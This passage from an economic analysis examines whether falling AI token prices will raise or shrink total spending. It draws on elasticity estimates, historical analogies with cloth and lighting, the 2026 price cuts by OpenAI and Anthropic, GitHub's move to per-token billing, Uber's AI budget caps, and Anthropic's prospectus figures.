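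Switching can reduce total spending even when it raises spending on the discounted model. During the offer, Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens. A customer who moved a million input tokens to Luna from a model that cost $1 per million saved 90 cents. To make up for that lost spending, OpenRouter's customers would have had to use Luna for nine million input tokens of new work.

After the half-price offer ended and the price of both models roughly doubled, average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. A better explanation than the price rise is that some large customers had started to build the models into their work and were still expanding their use. Only 32% of those who had tried the models kept using them, so the customers who stayed must have been much bigger than average. Six days is a short period, but the pattern fits the delayed response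 that Demirer and colleagues thought daily data might miss.

### When quality improves at the same time

Estimates that cover longer periods or more models have a different weakness, because other things vary along with price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compares usage of many models with the prices customers paid. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of less than 0.1.

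That figure is weak evidence of what would happen if one model's price fell. Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 9,000 times as much as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, even though it cost nearly 40 times as much per token, because it was a far better product. The same problem affected Demirer and colleagues' −0.55, and nothing corrects for it here. *State of AI* makes no claim about cause, but it reports "some evidence" of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products.

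Exponential View's estimate is much higher. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy*, a short summary of Exponential View's research, reports that a 10% fall in the token price raises use by 12% to 18%, which would increase spending by 1% to 6%. Kostov took the figures from a newsletter and gives no method, so it is unclear whether the researchers separated the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models.

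The consulting firm Bain, whose figures Rogelberg also reports, compared totals for all of 2025. Token costs halved and the number of tokens grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level. The table converts each result into an elasticity, as if price alone explained the difference in use, and applies that elasticity to a 90% price cut.

| Source | Comparison | Implied elasticity | Spending after a 90% cut, as a multiple of spending before |
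|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Cheap and expensive models | 0.05–0.07 | 0.1 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Providers of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| OpenRouter | Luna before and during the discount, less Sol's growth | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Exponential View, in Kostov | Not stated | 1.1–1.6 | 1.2–3.7 |
| a16z | OpenRouter totals during 2025 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Bain, in Rogelberg | Totals, December 2024 to December 2025 | 2.5 | 29 |

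No single market could plausibly produce all of these figures. The highest come from totals over time, so they include the effect of every improvement in the models as if it were a response to price.

It is hard to tell from totals like Bain's how much lower prices raised use. The price halved and use rose to 5.5 times its old level, so spending rose to 2.75 times. If the true elasticity was 0.5, the lower price multiplied use by 1.4, and better models and new customers multiplied it by another 3.9. If it was 1.5, the lower price multiplied use by 2.8 and everything else by 1.9. If prices halved again and nothing else changed, spending would fall by 29% in the first case but rise by 41% in the second.

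Besides lower prices, Bain's analysts point to companies that upgraded to newer models and to agents that use more tokens per request. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the surge in demand in early 2026 to AI suddenly becoming useful in one field, software development. That was a shift of the demand curve, not a response to lower prices. Evans also notes that AI companies have been short of computing capacity since 2022. When a seller adds capacity and relaxes its usage limits, customers can use more even if the price stays the same.

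Some of the growth happened while prices were rising. Tunguz (2026) points out in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Extra spending on a more expensive model cannot be a Jevons effect unless the model uses so many fewer tokens that each task costs less.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tries to separate the effect of price from that of quality by using price changes linked to outside events, such as competition from DeepSeek. In two versions of the analysis, a 10% price cut raises tokens per request by only about 1%. In a third version, which fails a standard statistical test, a price cut lowers tokens per request.

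Over the same months, the average request by a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The researchers could not determine how much of this growth was due to price, because customers send their most complicated work to the most capable models. Their estimates also leave out any increase in the number of requests or customers.

The price cuts of summer 2026 did not bring an obvious boom in spending. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that by September "multiple metrics" had started "to move in a negative direction" as AI companies cut prices and customers switched to cheaper models. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern in the short run. But companies were also tightening their AI budgets, which would have reduced spending at any price, and OpenAI's revenue still grew quickly over the summer.

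### Cloth, steel and light

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper, so an estimate from 2025 may not hold for long. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains the change with a simple model of cloth. People will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. Each fall in price makes new uses worth paying for, and how much demand responds depends on how many new uses there are compared with the uses people already pay for.

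The same idea applies to a business that has 100 tasks, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and delegates to AI every task worth more than the price.

| Price per task | Tasks delegated | Spending | Elasticity at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10 | $90 | 9 |
| $7 | 30 | $210 | 2.3 |
| $5 | 50 | $250 | 1 |
| $3 | 70 | $210 | 0.4 |
| $1 | 90 | $90 | 0.1 |

Price cuts raise spending until the price reaches $5, and further cuts lower it. At $1 the business delegates nine times as many tasks as at $9 and spends the same amount. Bessen proves that elasticity also starts above 1 and ends below 1 if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution.

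The American textile industry went through both stages. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, which made cloth far cheaper, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Employment grew even though each yard took much less labour. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but people already had most of the cloth they wanted. Makers of broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes the loss partly to imports but mostly to technology and changing demand.

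Employment in steel and cars also rose for decades and then fell. Bessen estimates that elasticity across the three industries ranged from 2.13 to 6.77 in the early years and from 0.02 to 0.16 more than a century later.

Bessen's result about jobs also applies to spending, because wages are the only cost in the simple model and an industry's sales therefore equal its wage bill. If employment in an industry rises and then falls, spending on its product relative to the average wage does the same. In a summary for the economics research site VoxEU, Bessen expects many of today's industries to follow this path.

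Spending can keep rising for two centuries as prices fall. Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, found that the real price of artificial light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000 while consumption grew 40,000-fold, which implies that real spending grew about 13-fold. Population growth, higher incomes and better-quality light also contributed to the increase. Attributing all the growth in consumption to price would give an elasticity of 1.3 but would ignore these other causes, and the same calculation with Bain's figures for AI would make the same mistake.

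Demand for AI is probably at different stages for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation in late 2025, and $1.40 for work on search-engine rankings. Translation and trivia are cheap and little used, and *State of AI* suggests that such tasks may already be "solved". If so, further price cuts would mostly save customers money. Long agent tasks are more like cloth in the early nineteenth century, because they are expensive and most businesses have delegated few of them. As their price falls, demand for them could also become inelastic, unless better models keep adding new tasks.

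## The case that competition will shrink revenue

Competition drives much of the fall in AI prices, and it could reduce what the leading companies earn even if people use more AI every year. A company that releases a better model can charge a premium only until rivals offer the same capability for far less. Most work doesn't need the best model, so customers can move that work to a cheaper one.

*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) cites Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, who said the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic is making it harder for them to profit from AI. Optimistic investors expect better models to cost more, he said, but "that is not how normal technology makes it to market."

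Lower revenue for the leading companies doesn't necessarily mean lower total spending. Suppose customers spend $100, all of it with one company.

| What happens next | The company's revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Half the work moves to a rival that charges the same | $50 | $100 |
| The company cuts its price by 40% and keeps all the work | $60 | $60 |
| 80% of the work moves to a model that costs 87% less | $20 | $30 |
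| The same move, and use of the cheaper model then grows tenfold | $20 | $124 |

In the last case, the company loses 80% of its revenue while total spending grows by 24%. Price cuts and lost customers are therefore much better evidence that one seller is in trouble than that the market is shrinking.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The lowest price for GPT-4-level capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, and Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching o1, OpenAI's later reasoning model, fell at least as fast. Stanford's AI Index found a similar pattern for GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. The price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

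The price of a typical product fell much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier of models, a fall of about 72% in two years, and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. Both estimates are rough because prices within each tier vary widely. But cheap models also improved greatly over this period, so a customer who wanted only GPT-4's abilities saved far more than the fall in any one tier's prices.

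Some of the decline came from rivals cutting into high profit margins. DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the premium for reasoning models reflected market power rather than the cost of running them.

Open-weight models put the most pressure on prices because any company with enough chips can run them. OpenRouter now spreads requests across more than 80 providers, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, an open-weight model cost 87% to 90% less than a closed model with the same intelligence score. A forum post from April 2026, *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, puts the discount at 81% on comparable platforms.

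The discount is smaller near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed one by three points and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimates that open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length a little over four months after closed models can. It concludes that both kinds can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. However, it counts a model as able to handle a task if the model succeeds half the time, which is not often enough for many businesses.

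If open-weight models trail by four months, a developer that releases a better model every four months always has one that those rivals can't match. The argument for falling revenue therefore depends on how many customers will pay for that lead.

### How much work needs the best model

Most AI usage goes to models well below the frontier. In December 2025, about nine in ten tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Demand among Microsoft's cloud customers wasn't concentrated at the frontier either. Demirer and colleagues suggest that for many uses the extra intelligence isn't worth its price.

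More recent data point the same way. Fortune, citing Ramp's figures for American businesses, reports that frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September.

But most of the money is spent on expensive models. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that passes requests from companies' applications to many developers' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July, open-weight models processed 36% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 8.6% of the spending, while Anthropic's models processed 30% of the tokens and accounted for 65% of the spending. Vercel concludes that the price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it." Vercel values every request at list price, so these figures ignore any discounts that large customers negotiate.

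A cheaper model can also cost more overall if it needs more attempts to complete a task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers should compare the cost of a completed task, which is the token bill for one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed. It says a model that costs a quarter as much per attempt and needs three attempts is no cheaper, but three attempts would cost 25% less. That claim holds only if failures have other costs, such as an employee's time.

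Those costs can reverse the comparison. Suppose a leading model succeeds 85% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, a cheap one succeeds 65% of the time and costs 50 cents, and the business retries until it gets a correct result.

- If software checks the results for free, a finished task costs $5.88 with the leading model and $0.77 with the cheap one.
- If an employee spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, a finished task costs $29.41 with the leading model and $31.54 with the cheap one.

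In practice the cheap model may do worse than this because, as PitchBook points out, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Cheap models are therefore most competitive where mistakes are easy to catch or don't matter much.

Open-weight developers have also started to compete for more valuable work. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two Chinese models built for long agent tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. These two models accounted for all of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending through Vercel's gateway in July. The four largest frontier developers' share fell to 89%, after at least seven months at 93% or more. But total spending grew 37% that month, so the four companies' combined sales through the gateway rose by at least 22%.

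### The price cuts of 2026

Closed models used to keep their launch prices. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the price of an average closed-model token had a 0.9% chance of changing in a given week, compared with 10.5% for an open-weight token. In June 2026, however, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was considering steep cuts to win business customers back from Anthropic, according to *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026). The table lists some of the changes that followed, with prices per million input and output tokens. Most come from the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

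| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | From $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | Stays at $2 and $10 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | From $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, for three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Same $10 and $50 as Fable 5, but cached input falls from $1 to $0.25 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5 |
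| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10, half the temporary price of GPT-5.6 Sol |

Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's price to $3 and $15 in September. It dropped the plan less than two weeks after OpenAI's July price cuts and gave no reason, according to The Stack.

The saving on Fable 5.1 is larger than its unchanged list price suggests, because agents reread so much cached text. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that the change should make long-running agents cheaper to run. Woolf estimates that it cuts the cost of coding with an agent by 70% to 75%. That would be right if cached text made up nearly the whole bill, but new input and output cost far more per token. For an agent whose tokens are 97% cached, 2% new input and 1% output, 100 million tokens cost $167 on Fable 5 and about $94 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 44%.

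OpenAI and Anthropic both say they cut prices because their models had become cheaper to run. But they could have kept the savings as profit, and competition is the more likely reason they didn't. Woolf points out that at its old price, GPT-5.6 Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality and cost per task.

So far the price cuts have cost Anthropic fairly little. Price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 3.5% of the third quarter's revenue, which still grew because customers used more. But the quarter ended on 30 September, so it included only a month of Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input and nine days of Opus 5.5. A full quarter at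 the new prices would show a larger effect.

Anthropic could also lose customers. By October, OpenAI was gaining ground on it, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026).

### What customers pay on average

A customer's average price per token depends on list prices, which models they choose and how much of their text comes from the cache. Analysts call this average the effective price.

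Effective prices in the first five months of 2026 gave little support to the case for falling revenue. They fell only 6%, after falling 39% in the second half of 2025, according to YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026). YipitData combined OpenRouter's data with a panel of businesses that spend about $20 billion a year on cloud services. Prices on OpenRouter had fallen about 15% by the end of March, but the businesses paid much the same as before and moved more of their use to expensive models. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) found that list prices for flagship models had fallen for a while and then risen.

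Effective prices fell sharply over the summer.

| Source | Period | Change in effective price |
|---|---|---|
| YipitData | July to December 2025 | −39% |
| YipitData | January to May 2026 | −6% |
| Ramp, in Fortune | March to September 2026 | −41% |
| Vercel, in Woolf | April 2026 to Vercel's October report | −57% |

Most of the 57% fall in price came after August, around the time of September's list-price cuts. In May, Vercel's customers paid almost 20% more per token than in April, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). The price was flat in June and fell 13.6% in July because customers chose cheaper models. With June's mix of models, it would hardly have changed. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2% in August, which left the price only about a fifth below April's level.

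Total spending on the gateway kept rising while the price fell. Woolf attributes this to models "getting better faster than they're getting cheaper", but new customers joining the gateway may also have contributed, since they add to its total even if the market as a whole isn't growing.

### Open-weight models' share of use

In 2025 one could reasonably argue that open-weight models had reached a limit. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to popular closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. They also suggest reasons why many customers stay with closed models despite the price gap: test scores may not capture real differences in quality, and some customers worry about privacy or want better support.

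But developers of closed models can undercut one another too, and the return to closed models did not bring back high prices. YipitData found that the effective price on OpenRouter fell 44% in the second half of 2025 as xAI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM, gained customers.

In 2026, open-weight models more than regained the share they had lost.

| Date | Share of OpenRouter's tokens | Share of Vercel's tokens |
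|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | – |
| August 2025 | 45% | – |
| December 2025 | 25% | – |
| April 2026 | – | 11% |
| June 2026 | – | 29% |
| July 2026 | – | 36% |
| August 2026 | – | 56% |
| November 2026 | 72% | – |

The November figure comes from an AI-written summary in SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026). It is close to the 69% in Tunguz's earlier snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Vercel's June figure is from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens reached a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

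These shares overstate how much revenue closed models have lost. In one week of early December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens, by far the most in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* and about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 costs at least 28 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Flash did at its launch in April. If the newer DeepSeek model has the same price and both models handle a similar mix of input and output tokens, customers spent at least three and a half times as much on Opus 5.5 as on the DeepSeek model.

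OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. It processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, including 111 trillion by six Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Fireworks, which runs open-weight models, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customized models alone, or more than 280 trillion a week. Lambert (2026) gives that daily figure in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". OpenRouter also leaves out the many users of closed models who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

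### Scarce computing capacity

A shortage of computing capacity can hold prices up despite strong competition. Suppose a company has enough chips to serve 100 million tokens a day and sells them all at $10 per million, for $1,000. If it cuts the price to $8, more customers want to buy, but it has no spare chips to serve them and earns only $800. Rivals can't take its customers as long as they have no spare capacity either. Providers of open-weight models need the same kinds of chips, so a shortage limits them as well.

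If capacity across the market doubles, some chips will be idle at the old price. Each seller can earn more by undercutting the others, so prices fall until customers use the extra capacity. The effect on spending depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.1, the price would fall by 47% and spending would rise by about 6%. At 0.5, the price would fall by 75% and spending would halve. Better models could soften the fall in price by giving customers more uses for the capacity.

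Computing capacity was still scarce in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus says that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, Nolan reports. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had already cut their prices in a price war, partly because models had become more efficient. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5, which means the same chips can serve more customers.

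The shortage could ease as new data centres open. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If demand falls short, it will still owe much of that money, so it would do better to sell the capacity cheaply than to leave it idle. Anthropic also expects to replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure. That would let it cut prices further without making a loss.

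## The case that buyers will limit their spending

Anthropic has committed to paying for computing years ahead, but most of its customers haven't committed to buying from it that far ahead. People who expect spending to fall argue that much of the demand in 2025 and early 2026 was artificial. Flat fees made extra use free, investors covered losses, and some managers rewarded employees for using as much AI as they could. They predict that buyers will cut back once they have to pay for every token and see little extra profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that Anthropic's business customers, its greatest strength, could become its weak point "if businesses start to rebel against AI costs."

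### The end of flat-rate plans

Until June 2026, GitHub Copilot subscribers got a monthly allowance of requests, and a quick question could use as much of it as a coding session in which an agent worked for hours. GitHub (2026) says it absorbed much of the rising cost of the long sessions and calls the arrangement "no longer sustainable". On 1 June it kept its subscription prices but replaced the allowance with credit, which customers spend on tokens at each model's list price.

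Anthropic also moved from a flat fee to charging by the token, Fortune (2026) reports. The research firm Sacra gives Anthropic's current terms for businesses in its company profile, *Anthropic*. OpenAI's change to its chat prices for large customers is a third example.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Business | $19 per user a month, with an allowance of requests | $19 per user a month, including $19 of tokens |
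| Copilot Enterprise | $39 per user a month, with an allowance of requests | $39 per user a month, including $39 of tokens |
| Claude for enterprises | Flat fee | From $20 per user a month, plus all use at list price |
| OpenAI chat for large customers | Charge per message | Charge per token |

A company with 100 developers on Copilot Business pays $1,900 a month in subscriptions. Before June, that was its whole bill if its requests stayed within the old allowance. From June to August, GitHub gave business customers $30 of credit per user, so if each developer's agents used $60 of tokens a month, the company would have paid $4,900 a month. From September, with the credit down to $19, it would pay $6,000, more than three times its bill before June. Heavy users therefore didn't see a full-price bill until the autumn.

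Charging by the token should reduce use, but it can still raise spending. For a flat $100 a month, the earlier example's business, with 100 tasks worth between $0 and $10 each, will delegate all of them, including those worth only a few cents. At $5 per task, it delegates the 50 most valuable and pays $250, so use halves while spending rises by 150%. If each task costs the seller $2 to run, the seller goes from losing $100 a month to making $150.

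GitHub gave customers new ways to limit their spending. Administrators can set a budget for the whole business, a department or a single user, and can block further use once the credit runs out. Under the old plan, a customer who used up the allowance could continue with a cheaper model. GitHub's announcement came before the change, so it can't show how customers responded.

Some flat fees remain. Copilot's simplest feature, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, still costs nothing extra. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that he expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions.

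### Uber's AI budget

The ride-hailing company Uber encouraged its engineers to use more AI with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their total use. It then spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). A ranking like this rewards spending instead of results, because a team can move up by having an agent reread a large program needlessly, a practice programmers call "tokenmaxxing".

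About a third of Uber's engineers used Claude Code in February, and 84% did in March, according to Forbes figures cited by Quartz (2026). A typical engineer's bill was $150 to $250 a month, but the heaviest users' bills could reach $2,000. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, used $1,200 of tokens in a two-hour demonstration.

These bills are small compared with the $3.4 billion that Uber spent on research and development in 2025. More than 11,000 engineers would each have to spend $250 a month to add 1% to that total. The heaviest users raise the average, but Uber probably exceeded its budget because it set the budget before most engineers used agents, not because it couldn't afford the tools. Even so, Uber's chief executive said the company was slowing its hiring to offset the cost of AI.

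Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). That limit is at least six times the typical bill, so it restricts only the heaviest users. It allows $18,000 a year for a single tool, almost nine times what firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey planned to spend per employee on all AI.

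By late August, Uber's agents were handling 9.4 times as many requests per week as in February, yet the company's total AI spending had been stable since April. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) describes how Uber did this:

- Software sends each task to a suitable model, and small tasks go to cheaper ones.
- A session can hold at most 400,000 tokens of text, even if the model accepts a million.
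- Engineers see the running cost of a session on their screens.
- The cache keeps text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than that.

The cost per request with the same model fell almost 34% from its April peak, which by itself lets a fixed budget cover about 50% more requests. Any further growth since April would have had to come from moving work to cheaper models. Neppalli Naga credits experiments with open-weight models for part of the saving.

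Uber's spending levelled off, but well above its original plan. It used up a year's budget in four months, an average of three times the planned rate. If its bills were still rising when the money ran out, its spending since April has been at least that high. Uber's experience is evidence that companies will limit the growth of their AI bills, but not that they will cut them.

If other companies follow the same path, each one's bill will jump when its employees start using agents and then level off. Total spending would keep growing only while more companies adopted agents, or if better models caused another jump. Many companies seem not to have reached the first jump yet, since most firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey planned to spend very little.

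Like Uber, Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is reassessing its use of AI, according to Quartz. A commentary from the research firm Forrester, *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, says that some organisations "have already pulled back because of consumption costs."

### Subsidised and circular demand

A start-up that builds its product on another company's model can pay full price for tokens and sell to its users at a loss. If it has 10,000 users who each pay $20 a month and use $50 of tokens, the users pay $200,000 a month, the model maker receives $500,000, and the start-up's investors cover the difference. If the investors stop paying, the start-up has to charge $50, and half the users might leave. The model maker's revenue from the start-up would then fall by half to $250,000, even though users would be paying 25% more in total.

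Suppliers can inflate sales by investing in their own customers. If a cloud provider invests $1 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends that money on the provider's computing, the provider reports $1 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by the same three companies, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Most buyers on these marketplaces are presumably other businesses that want Claude for their own use, so this revenue is probably not circular. A circular arrangement would mainly inflate the cloud providers' revenue from Anthropic, and only if Anthropic paid them with investors' money.

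Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports, compared with a $2 billion shortfall a year earlier. The company therefore didn't need investors' money to cover its running costs. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

Anthropic was also not selling below cost on average. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its entire computing and infrastructure bill, including the cost of developing new models, down from 2.08 times the quarter before. Some heavy subscribers may still cost more than they pay. The cash figures also don't show how many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups spending investors' money.

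Anthropic would also lose some sales if it enforced its own rules, however much the customers valued the service. Customers who were breaking those rules accounted for between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one.

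### What buyers get for their money

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for Uber's customers. "That link is not there yet," he said on a podcast, Fortune reported.

In the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

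However, McKinsey's figure is a share of companies, not of spending. AI spending is concentrated in a few firms, and if most of them are among the 37%, most of the money could be earning a return.

Many large companies also spend too little on AI for it to have a visible effect on profit. Half of the Fortune 500 are among Anthropic's $100,000-a-year customers. Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter, which would be less than $10 million for a company with $10 billion of expenses. Even if that company got back twice what it spent, its profit would rise by less than $10 million, which executives could easily miss.

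Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases). A likely reason is that people still have to review the code, test it and decide what is worth releasing.

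*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that the extra code is mostly junk. But developers who have to submit twice as many changes can split the same work into smaller pieces, and a change can stay in the code without being worth much.

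None of this proves that buyers are losing money, because at ordinary levels of use AI needs to add very little output to cover its cost. The table shows how much extra output would cover different AI bills for a programmer who costs $150,000 a year and produces work worth the same amount.

| AI bill per year | Extra output needed |
|---|---|
| $3,000, the upper end of a typical Uber engineer's bill | 2% |
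| $18,000, Uber's cap for one coding tool | 12% |
| $600,000, the median OpenAI researcher's use at list prices | 400% |

If AI raised the value of the programmer's work by 30%, in line with the rise in releases, the employer could spend up to $45,000 a year, fifteen times the bill in the first row, and still break even. If the extra releases were worth only a tenth as much as the earlier ones, which is possible given the weak growth in downloads, the limit would be $4,500. The evidence on returns therefore gives much more reason to doubt that spending per programmer will rise to OpenAI's level than to expect it to fall from Uber's.

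### What Anthropic's customers have done so far

Anthropic's share prospectus is strong evidence against the idea that flat fees created most of the demand. About 80% of the company's first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that paid by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The prospectus is weaker evidence against the claim about leaderboards, because an employer can encourage wasteful use while paying for every token.

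Customers who paid by use did not cut their overall spending in the summer. Sacra puts revenue from them at $26.3 billion for the first nine months of the year, which implies about $13.2 billion for the third quarter. That is about as much as they spent in the previous six months, despite the price cuts.

Sacra also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure is usually the current spending of customers a company had a year ago, as a percentage of what they spent then. It excludes customers who joined since. Companies calculate it in different ways, and Sacra doesn't define it. On the usual definition, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Its total revenue grew about thirteenfold, so those customers would account for roughly two thirds of the total and new ones for the rest.

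That was far more than outside analysts had expected. In June, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

But the retention rate can be high even when many customers spent less or left. Imagine ten customers who each spent $100 last year. If four leave, five spend the same and one raises its spending to $8,500, the total goes from $1,000 to $9,000 and retention is 900%. The measure also lags changes in behaviour. A customer whose bill jumped in the spring and then stayed flat, as Uber's did, would keep pushing the rate up until the following spring.

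Customers could also cut their spending quickly. Kahn reports from the prospectus that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with "limited or no notice." Rolfes described the revenue to Morningstar as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

At the end of June, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic $10.8 billion that it had not yet earned, slightly less than its second-quarter revenue. By the end of September, that figure had grown by 28% to $13.8 billion, while quarterly revenue had grown by 47%, so contracts covered a smaller part of the business. Anthropic owed its suppliers about five times that $13.8 billion over the following twelve months.

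Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. But Forrester advises buyers to resist long-term contracts, and Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because another company could overtake today's leader.

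Spellbook, which sells AI software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic lost revenue, but total spending on AI may not have changed.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. Losing one of average size would cut revenue by about 5%. The company's dependence on them seems to be declining. The top five accounted for 21% of third-quarter revenue, down from about 29% in the first half if the same five companies led throughout.

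Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, as Nolan reports, and tighter budgets may be part of the reason. Mowshowitz thinks the models mattered more, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, and thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth.

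## Whether revenue has followed model quality at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales can help test whether better models bring new spending or only move customers between sellers. If better models bring new spending, the two companies' combined revenue should rise as their models improve. Otherwise, one company's gains should be matched by losses at the other.

### Anthropic's growth since 2025

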